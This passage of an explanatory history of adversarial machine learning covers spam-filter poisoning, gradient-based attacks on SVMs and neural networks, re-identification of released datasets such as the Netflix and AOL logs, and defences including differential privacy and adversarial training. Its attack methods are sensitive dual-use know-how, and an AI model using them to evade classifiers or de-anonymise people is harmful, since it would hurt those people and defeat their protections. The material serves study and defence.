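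Kearns and Li's theorem on malicious errors implies that an adversary who controls 1% of the examples can force an error of about 1% on any learner. But it doesn't limit the damage to a particular program, and SpamBayes did far worse because it treats words as independent and lets one message change the scores of 90,000 of them. The 1% figure also understates the attacker's effort. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail combined, so each was roughly 300 times as long as an average message.

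A focused attack aims to block one particular email, so it doesn't need a dictionary. For example, a contractor could send the victim spam containing the names of a rival firm, its products and its staff, so that the filter hides the rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, using 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000. The attack messages made up 6% of the training mail, though the paper gives the figure as 16%. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in a target email changed its classification 60% of the time.

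They proposed two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains small filters with and without each new message and compares their accuracy on mail whose labels are known. If the message clearly lowers accuracy, RONI excludes it from the training data. In the first tests, which used a validation set of 50 messages, each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every attack email and no other messages.

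In larger tests reported in the group's 2010 article, RONI again rejected every dictionary email, but it also rejected about 3% of legitimate messages. With no attack under way, using RONI lowered the share of legitimate messages that SpamBayes classified correctly from 97% to 95%. It raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some legitimate messages had made the filter worse at recognizing spam. Training took about a hundred times as long with RONI. Barreno and colleagues also warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which are the most important ones for a filter to train on.

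RONI did little against focused attacks. It removed only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. The defence measures harm to mail the owner already has, but a focused attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet. Neither paper reports an adaptive attack on RONI, such as spreading the dictionary over many short messages that each do a little damage.

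The second defence moved the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so it may leave the ranking of messages intact. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never marked ham as spam, but it called almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack was only 1% of the mail. Users would not lose messages, but they would have to sort most of the spam by hand.

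### Did spammers poison filters?

People who built spam filters were less worried. Graham-Cumming had noticed in 2006 that opinions on poisoning followed commercial interest. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said it worked, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect. He therefore reviewed the published experiments, including a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. In that report, common English words in spam cut the share of blocked messages that were spam from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

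Graham-Cumming also tried an attack of his own, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one meaningless eight-letter word, to dilute the probability of every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate email. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable", and called for more research in case spammers found a better method first.

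Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed that an attacker could exploit a detail of how POPFile counted words to get spam delivered. POPFile counted repetitions of a word within a message, whereas SpamBayes counted only the number of messages in which the word appeared.

When the Berkeley paper came out in April 2008, Justin Mason, who had worked on the 2004 report, posted it to the SpamBayes mailing list. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) wrote that the attack was very similar to the one in his report, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. He wondered how long the messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of words a filter learns from each message. But he thought RONI might be worth implementing anyway.

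Mason's testimony is good evidence about dictionary attacks on the filters he knew, though he would have found a focused attack on one company much harder to notice. His account also makes economic sense, because a spammer who ruins a filter has to pay for all the poisoned mail and then wait for annoyed users to switch the filter off, which helps every other spammer just as much. Adding good words to spam gets the spammer's own message delivered at once. The incentives are different when one filter serves very many people, as in the later attacks on Gmail. Those attackers wanted their own messages accepted, a goal the SpamBayes experiments had ruled out by assuming that every attack email was labeled "spam".

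### Poisoning by following a gradient

The attacks on SpamBayes relied on knowing how the filter counts words. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to compute a harmful training example for a more complicated learner, the support vector machine. It separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on both sides, while allowing some errors. The boundary depends only on the examples at the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. Mathematical functions called kernels also allow curved boundaries.

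The attacker wants to add one example, $x_c$, with a fixed false label, that makes the trained machine as bad as possible. To measure the damage, the attacker collects $m$ other examples $x_k$ with true labels $y_k$, equal to +1 or −1, and looks for the $x_c$ that maximises

$$L(x_c)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_k\,f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr),$$

where $f_{x_c}$ is the output of the machine after training on the poisoned data. Each term is zero if the machine classifies an example correctly with room to spare, and grows as the example moves towards the wrong side.

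Choosing the attack point $x_c$ is difficult because every change to it changes the trained machine. But a small movement of the point shifts the boundary smoothly as long as the same examples continue to determine it, so Biggio and colleagues could calculate the gradient, the direction in which moving $x_c$ increases the loss fastest. Their procedure copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label. It then alternates between training the machine and moving the point a small step along the gradient until the loss stops rising. It may stop at a local peak instead of the most damaging point.

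Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, using classifiers trained on 100 images each to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they showed, adding a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search for that image started from a randomly chosen image with the wrong label, which did much less harm. As the search went on, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened, making the digit look more like a 1. With several attack images the error rose further on average, but the results varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small datasets. One image in 100 has more influence than one in a million would, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a large system.

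The attacker in these experiments knew the whole training set, which is generally unrealistic according to the paper, although similar data might serve as a substitute. The attacker also chose the false label. Users of a spam filter label their own mail, so a spammer would need a message that users would mislabel. Finally, the procedure produces a list of numbers, which somebody has to turn back into a real object. This is easy with images of digits because the numbers are the brightness of the pixels, but there may be no sensible email with exactly the calculated features. The same problem arises when an attacker uses gradients to disguise an input from a trained nonlinear classifier, and it is smallest for images.

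## Released datasets and the invention of differential privacy, 1997–2011

The researchers who poisoned SpamBayes could test their attack on real email because Enron's messages were public. Most records about people are private, so an organisation that wants outsiders to analyse them must decide what to release. In the 1990s and 2000s, organisations commonly deleted names, addresses and other obvious identifiers and released the rest.

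### The governor's hospital record

*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reported that 37 US states required the collection of hospital data. In Massachusetts, the commission that bought health insurance for state employees held nearly a hundred facts about each medical visit by about 135,000 employees and their relatives. It believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry.

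The records still contained each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. The voter list for the city of Cambridge contained the same three facts along with names, and Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought it for $20. She used it to look for William Weld, the state's governor. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. The medical record with those three values was presumably his. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census figures that the same three facts were likely to single out 87% of the US population.

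Barth-Jones (2012) argued in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the match was less certain than it looked. The voter list covered only about 55% of the people in Cambridge, so an unregistered man in the same ZIP code could have shared Weld's date of birth. Barth-Jones estimated a 62% chance that no other man there did. The identification was secure because newspapers had reported Weld's hospital stay and diagnosis after he collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. Barth-Jones also cited a later estimate that ZIP code, date of birth and sex single out 63% of Americans, not 87%.

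His criticism shows that an attacker with only a voter list would often be unsure of a match. But it also shows that news reports can identify a patient without a voter list, and the commission could not control what newspapers printed.

Sweeney's remedy was a rule called k-anonymity. The data holder first lists the quasi-identifiers, the attributes that outsiders might find in another source, such as birth date and ZIP code. It then blurs or removes values until every combination of quasi-identifiers in the table belongs to at least $k$ records. These four rows come from her example with $k=2$:

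| Race | Born | Sex | ZIP | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | short breath |
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |

Someone who knows that a man matches the first two rows can't tell which record is his. The last two rows also satisfy the rule, but both women have hypertension, so anyone who knows that a particular woman is in that group learns her diagnosis. The rule also depends on choosing the right quasi-identifiers. Sweeney assumed that the data holder could, and acknowledged that a mistake would leave people easier to identify.

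### Search logs and film ratings

To help academic researchers, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by roughly 658,000 users in August 2006, with a number replacing each user's name. In an apology that Arrington (2006) reprinted in *AOL*, the company said that it had supplied no personally identifiable data but that searches "can sometimes include such information".

Two days later, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) named one of the users. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold and for homes sold in a particular subdivision. The reporters traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. The same words in a search log can be both sensitive and identifying, so no list of quasi-identifiers would have separated the two.

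That October, the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It published 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, for contestants to train their programs on. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably in the data, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of it.

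In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much an attacker would need to know about someone to find their record. Their program compares a few facts about a person with every published record and adds up the matches. It gives more weight to rarely rated films, so a film that 100 subscribers have rated counts 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 have rated. The program selects a record only if its score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports that the person is probably not in the sample.

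| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates correct to within 14 days | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates correct to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, two possibly wrong, no dates | 84% |

These figures come from simulations in which Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's knowledge from the records themselves. The simulations measured how little an attacker needs to know to find someone, but not how easily the attacker could learn it. Narayanan and Shmatikov thought a chat with a colleague about films might be enough. They also compared the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database and found two very strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate, but could not confirm either. If the matches were right, the data revealed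 one person's opinions on political and religious films that he had never posted publicly.

Netflix's alterations to the data did not prevent re-identification. Narayanan and Shmatikov located two acquaintances in the dataset and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have made the data less useful for the contest. k-anonymity would have failed too, because an attacker might know about any film, and most subscribers had no close match in the dataset. To make each subscriber indistinguishable from even one other, Netflix would have had to blur or delete most of the information that made the ratings worth studying.

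### Rebuilding a database from its statistics

An organisation can keep its records private and answer only statistical questions, but exact answers can still reveal information about individuals. Someone could ask how many state employees have hypertension, ask again excluding the governor, and subtract to learn whether the governor has it. A natural precaution is to add a small error to each answer.

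Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied how wrong a database's answers have to be to protect privacy. They treated the database as a string of $n$ bits, one per person, where a 1 might mean that the person has a disease. A user picks a group of people and asks how many 1s it contains.

Suppose an attacker with unlimited time asks about every possible group, and every answer is within $E$ of the truth. The attacker then searches for any string of bits that fits all the answers. At least one exists, because the real database fits. The string the attacker finds may mark some sick people as healthy. In the group made up of exactly those people, the real count is the size of the group, and the count from the attacker's string is zero. Both counts are within $E$ of the same published answer, so the group has at most $2E$ members. The same reasoning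 applies to healthy people marked as sick, so the string contains at most $4E$ mistakes in total. With 10,000 people and answers accurate to within 25, the attacker gets at least 99% of the records right.

Dinur and Nissim also showed that an attacker with realistic computing power, who could never ask $2^{10{,}000}$ questions, can reconstruct almost the whole database unless the errors are at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 for 10,000 people. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* cites a textbook's summary of the result, that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy. An organisation therefore has to limit the accuracy of its answers, their number, or both.

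### Limiting what one record can change

In 2006 Nissim and three co-authors proposed a definition of privacy that makes this trade-off measurable. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, called it ε-indistinguishability, and it is now known as differential privacy. Let $M$ be a program that answers questions about a database with some randomness, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two databases that are identical except that one contains one extra person. In the wording of the journal version, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), the program is ε-differentially private if

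$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs. Either database can take either place in the inequality, so adding or removing one person can't raise or lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

The number ε (epsilon) limits the loss of privacy, and whoever runs the database chooses it. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 1.65 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and about 148 at $\varepsilon=5$. At $\varepsilon=0$ the output can't depend on the data at all. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice is in a clinic's database. After one answer with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attacker's estimate can rise to at most about 62%. With $\varepsilon=5$ it could reach 99%.

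Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy doesn't require guessing what outsiders know. Its guarantee holds even against someone who has every record except Alice's, so newspaper reports and film websites can't weaken it.

To meet the definition, Dwork and colleagues add random noise in proportion to the sensitivity of the question, meaning the most that one person can change the true answer. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the true answer is $a$ and the sensitivity is $\Delta$, the probability density of publishing $t$ is

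$$p(t)=\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|t-a|/b},\qquad b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose 100 patients in the clinic's database, including Alice, have a certain disease, and the clinic chooses $\varepsilon=0.5$. One person's record can change the count by at most 1, so the noise scale is $b=1/0.5=2$. The published number will be off by 2 on average and will fall between 94 and 106 about 95% of the time.

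If the clinic publishes 103, an attacker can compare the probability density of that number with and without Alice in the data. With her, the true count is 100 and the density at 103 is $\tfrac14 e^{-1.5}\approx 0.056$; without her, the count is 99 and the density is $\tfrac14 e^{-2}\approx 0.034$. The ratio of the two densities is $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, exactly the permitted factor, and no other published number would give a larger ratio.

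The noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so an error of 2 is small for 100 patients and negligible for 100,000. But the noise grows with sensitivity, so if the clinic counted visits instead of patients and one patient could make up to ten, it would need a noise scale of 20.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Each additional answer weakens privacy. If the clinic answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, an attacker could average the answers and typically get within 0.3 of the true count. Lowd and Meek had made a similar point about spam filters that answer at random. Differential privacy tracks this loss by adding up the ε values of successive answers. Here they total 50, which is too high to protect anyone. Dwork and colleagues compared ε to a budget that a sequence of questions uses up. To keep the total for 100 questions at 0.5, the clinic could set ε to 0.005 for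 each, but the noise scale would then be 200, making a count of 100 useless. Researchers later applied the same accounting to the training of neural networks.

The guarantee also doesn't cover facts about a whole population. Dwork (2011) gave the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms Mary, but it would have harmed her even if she hadn't taken part in the study. Differential privacy limits the harm that comes from taking part. If it also hid the link between smoking and cancer, there would be no reason to do the study.

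The main objection is that noise makes data less accurate. Sweeney had already complained in 2002 that established methods of adding noise often ruined individual records. Small groups lose the most accuracy. If four people in a village have a disease, a noise scale of 2 will often give an answer between −2 and 10. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* describes hiding small groups as part of the design, and the risk of excluding minorities as a very hard problem.

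Differential privacy became the subject of a legal dispute over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau had already used a variation of it in OnTheMap, an online mapping tool, which Dwork and colleagues describe as the first large public implementation. When the Bureau extended the method to the census, Alabama sued in 2021, arguing that noisy local counts would be unfit for drawing electoral districts. The Bureau replied that its older protections no longer worked, because its staff had used the published tables from 2010 to reconstruct individual records and link many of them to names. It kept the state population totals exact and added noise to the counts for smaller areas. In June 2021 a federal court refused to block the plan.

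Dwork and colleagues point out that if the number of questions asked of survey data is limited, the noise can be well below the survey's existing sampling error. That argument doesn't help with a census, which tries to count everyone. Whoever chooses ε for a census has to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much privacy.

### Purchases visible in public recommendations

A company that neither publishes its data nor answers queries about them may still leak them through a product that learns from its customers. Online shops, for example, list items that buyers of a given item also bought. In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues inferred individual purchases and other transactions from changes in such lists.

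The attacker needs to know a few things the target has already bought, perhaps from the target's public reviews. Suppose Alice has reviewed five obscure books. When she buys a sixth, the shop's program counts one more customer who bought it along with each of the five, and the new book may appear or move up in several of those five books' lists at about the same time. Few other customers are likely to own all five, so an attacker who checks the lists every day can infer that Alice bought the sixth. The attacker doesn't need to create fake accounts or buy anything. The inference is harder with bestsellers, because one more sale barely changes their lists.

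*You Might Also Like* (2011), a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, explains that the researchers used public data from Amazon, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Hunch, and also tested a recommender they had built from the Netflix Prize data. Removing names would not have prevented the attack, because the lists contained none. Differential privacy applies in principle, but a shop that keeps updating its lists also keeps using up its privacy budget. The researchers wrote in the post that existing privacy technologies could not guarantee both acceptable recommendations and privacy, and warned that any feature that adapts to users' sensitive actions could leak them in the same way.

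## Deep networks and small changes to inputs, 2013–2026

A spammer can get past a linear filter by adding innocent words, because each word shifts the score by a fixed amount whatever else the message contains. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others. In the early 2010s, many researchers hoped this would make evasion much harder.

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, reported results that supported this hope. PDF files can carry malware, and their detector classified each file by the kinds of object it contained and how they were nested. In laboratory tests, a support vector machine with a curved boundary caught 99.9% of malicious files and wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 9,000.

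Šrndić and Laskov then attacked the nonlinear classifier. They assumed that an attacker can add harmless content to a malicious PDF but can't remove anything without risking breaking the exploit. They picked the file that the classifier most confidently called harmless and copied all its structural features into 5,000 malicious files. The number of malicious files that the classifier missed rose only from 28 to 30, while the same attack cut a linear classifier's accuracy to about 50%. Šrndić and Laskov gave the success rate as 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the features that mattered to the classifier lay behind a complex transformation that an attacker would struggle to invert.

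### Following the gradient

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues including Šrndić and Laskov (2017, first presented in 2013), described an attack that needs only the local slope of the classifier's score, so the attacker doesn't have to invert the transformation. Biggio and Laskov had already used gradients to poison a support vector machine, but the new attack did not alter the training data.

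Let $x^0$ be a malicious file, described by how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in it, and let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score, which is positive for files it calls malicious. The attacker looks for the altered file $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\; g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}\;\text{ and }\;x\ge x^0,$$

where $d$ counts the added keywords and the last condition rules out removing any. The program computes the gradient of $g$, which shows how much each keyword raises or lowers the score at that point, and takes a small step that lowers it. If the step goes beyond $d_{\max}$, the program moves back to the nearest permitted point. It repeats this until the score stops falling. For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack keeps adding the most useful keyword. With a curved boundary the gradient changes along the way, and the program recomputes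 it at each step.

Biggio and colleagues trained their classifiers on 500 files each and set the thresholds to flag 0.5% of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear classifier. Evading the nonlinear support vector machine took more keywords, but it also missed more files as the number of added keywords rose.

Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps, even though files that would evade the networks existed. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the objective, which favours files that resemble known harmless ones. This gave the search a direction to follow where the score was flat, and the attack began to work on neural networks too. Many later defences also looked secure because the search for evasive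 inputs stalled.

These experiments used keyword counts instead of Šrndić and Laskov's structural features, so they did not directly test the detector with the 0.025% result. But according to Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack in 2014 to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, showed how to evade structural detectors without a gradient. In their attack, called reverse mimicry, the attacker hides malicious content in a harmless PDF, so most of the file's structure is harmless.

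### School buses and ostriches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness without looking for a security problem. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet had won the main image-recognition competition, which used a collection of photographs called ImageNet, and researchers wanted to know how such networks worked. Many assumed that each unit in a network's upper layers stood for something meaningful, but Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret as single units. They then tested the assumption that a tiny change to an image would not change the network's answer.

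For an image $x$, they chose a wrong label $l$ and searched for a change $r$ that minimises

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l),$$

while keeping every pixel within the valid range of brightness. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. By adjusting $c$, they looked for the smallest change that worked. They found one for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs, including one of a school bus, as ostriches. The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

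Szegedy and colleagues called these images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network's accuracy was still 51%. A random change almost never points in a harmful direction, so a test on noisy images would have missed the weakness.

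Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an input that would produce an error. Biggio and colleagues instead allowed a fixed amount of change and used all of it to make the classifier as confident as possible in its error, because a defender could catch a file that barely crossed the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli complained that many later papers dated the field from Szegedy's discovery and overlooked a decade of earlier work on spam and malware.

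### One step for every pixel

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(w,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss on the image $x$ with the correct label $y$. The attack changes the pixels to raise this loss, which training had lowered by changing the weights $w$. The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$.

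Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation for why such small changes work. Researchers had suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear, with strange pockets between the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the networks were too linear. Consider a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.01 and that the attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If the attacker picks the harmful direction for each value, the effects all add up:

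$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

If the model converts its sum into a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 5.9 can lower its confidence in the right answer from 95% to 5%. Random changes of the same size to the pixels mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the sum by only about 0.015. An image with more pixels gives the attacker more small effects to add up, even though no single pixel changes by more.

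With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the one-step attack caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The change to the images is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet photographs for changes of between 2 and 32 brightness steps.

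The calculation shows that a linear model with many inputs must be vulnerable, but not that deep networks fail for the same reason. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many deep networks divide the space of inputs into regions and behave as a linear model within each one. If Goodfellow and colleagues were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the path between them was significantly less linear than a path in a random direction. The one-step attack works whichever explanation is correct. Theorists are still studying the cause, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

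### Transfer between models

Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop gradient attacks, because adversarial examples often transfer, which means an input computed to fool one model also fools another. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker only 100 files and the target's classifications of them. The attacker trained a substitute model, or surrogate, on these and used its gradient to alter files. The altered files evaded the target almost as often as files made with full knowledge of the target.

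Szegedy and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples made for one network fooled another, using two networks of different sizes that read handwritten digits. The smaller network misclassified 20% of the examples made for the larger one, and the larger network misclassified 7% of those made for the smaller one. Stronger random noise fooled neither network. Some examples also transferred between networks trained on separate sets of images. Goodfellow and colleagues thought examples transferred because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that aligns with one model's weights also aligns with another's.

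*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, barely visible pattern could make a network misclassify most of the photographs it was added to. The same pattern also worked well on other networks, so an attacker could prepare it in advance on a surrogate and might not need to compute a new change for each image.

### Defences that hid the gradient

The best-known early defence was defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The defender trains a first network, records the probability it gives to every class for each training image, and trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead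 of the plain labels.

During this training, the defender divides the networks' raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. If $T$ is 20 and the second network has to be 97% sure of one class over another, their divided scores must differ by about 3.5, so the network learns to produce raw scores that differ by about 70. The defender stops dividing by $T$ when the network is put into use. The probability of the wrong class is then about $e^{-70}$, or $4\times10^{-31}$, and the gradient that an attacker would follow is just as small. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$, and they attributed the network's robustness to this.

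Defensive distillation had made the gradient hard to use but had not moved the decision boundary far from the images. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the network's raw scores back down before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network assign 96.4% of digit images to a wrong class the attacker had chosen, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

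Soon afterwards, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three stronger attacks, one for each common way of measuring a change: the number of altered pixels ($L_0$), the straight-line distance between two images ($L_2$) and the largest change to any one value ($L_\infty$). All three succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. Carlini and Wagner also computed adversarial examples on an unprotected network, pushed them well past its decision boundary, and found that they transferred to the distilled one. Hiding the defended network's gradient doesn't affect this test, because the test doesn't use it.

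Other defences tried to detect and reject adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods in 2017, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, misleading or random, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence included a step with no usable gradient, they used the gradient of a smooth approximation instead. Where a defence changed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

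After that, more researchers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences, most of which had been tested this way by their inventors, and circumvented them all. No single attack worked on every defence, so they had to work out which part of each one made it difficult to attack, then design an objective that avoided that part. An inventor who runs a standard attack and adjusts a few settings may not do this, and has little reason to want the attack to succeed.

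Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of a programming error. Biggio reported that widely used software libraries had contained faulty versions of a standard attack, so some researchers may have mistaken the effects of a bug for robustness. A low success rate is good evidence for a defence only if the attack is known to work on similar undefended models, it uses everything the attacker could know, and someone has tried hard to make it succeed. Researchers later applied the same standard to defences for language models.

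### Training on attacks and averaging over noise

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with the one-step attack, and it reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size only reduced it to 86.2%. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, averaging 81.4% confidence in its mistakes.

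Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a defence that withstood stronger attacks. They stated the aim as a problem with two parts:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For each training image, the inner part finds the most harmful change $\delta_i$ that moves no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it by taking several small gradient steps from a random starting point.

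Training a network on altered images made in one step did not protect it against attacks that took several steps. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. A network trained on one-step examples correctly classified 95% of new one-step examples but none of those made in several steps. A network trained on several-step examples classified 45.8% correctly under a several-step attack, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary network.

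The defence reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%, and training took several times as much computation. It is also specific to the changes used in training, so a network that tolerates small changes to every pixel may still fail if somebody rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. The 45.8% accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed.

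Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made many copies of an image, added random bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and took a vote among the network's answers. If somebody moves the original image a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. Suppose a share $p$ of the copies gets the right label. After a change of length $r$, measured as straight-line distance, the share is still at least

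$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. The right label keeps its majority while this exceeds one half, which is true for every change shorter than the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The argument resembles differential privacy, and Lecuyer and colleagues had in fact derived an earlier, weaker guarantee of this kind from it.

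With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is about 0.64. The change in the earlier example, 1/255 in each of 150,528 values, has a length of about 1.52, which is too long for the guarantee to cover unless the network labels about 99.9% of the noisy copies correctly. The defender can extend the radius by adding more noise, but this also makes the images harder for the network to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images for changes shorter than 0.5, using a network that got 67% right without an attack. A comparable ordinary network gets about 76%. With four times as much noise, accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. Each certificate also required 100,000 noisy copies of the image, and it holds with very high probability instead of certainty because the defender estimates $p$ from those copies.

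Adversarial training usually scores better than certified defenses against known attacks, but a future attack could lower that score. A correct certificate holds against any attack, including future ones, as long as the change to the input stays within the certified radius.

### Attacks that companies have met

Many practitioners object that real attackers seldom need such methods. The attackers in the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues succeeded without computing gradients. Šrndić and Laskov saw something similar in a ten-week trial of their PDF detector. In October 2012 somebody, apparently using a program that makes random variations of a file, sent thousands of malicious PDFs to the file-checking service VirusTotal. The detector missed 1,842 of them, all with the same structure, and its miss rate that week was 37%. The detector was a research prototype, so the sender was presumably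 not targeting it. It classified these files correctly once they were in its training data.

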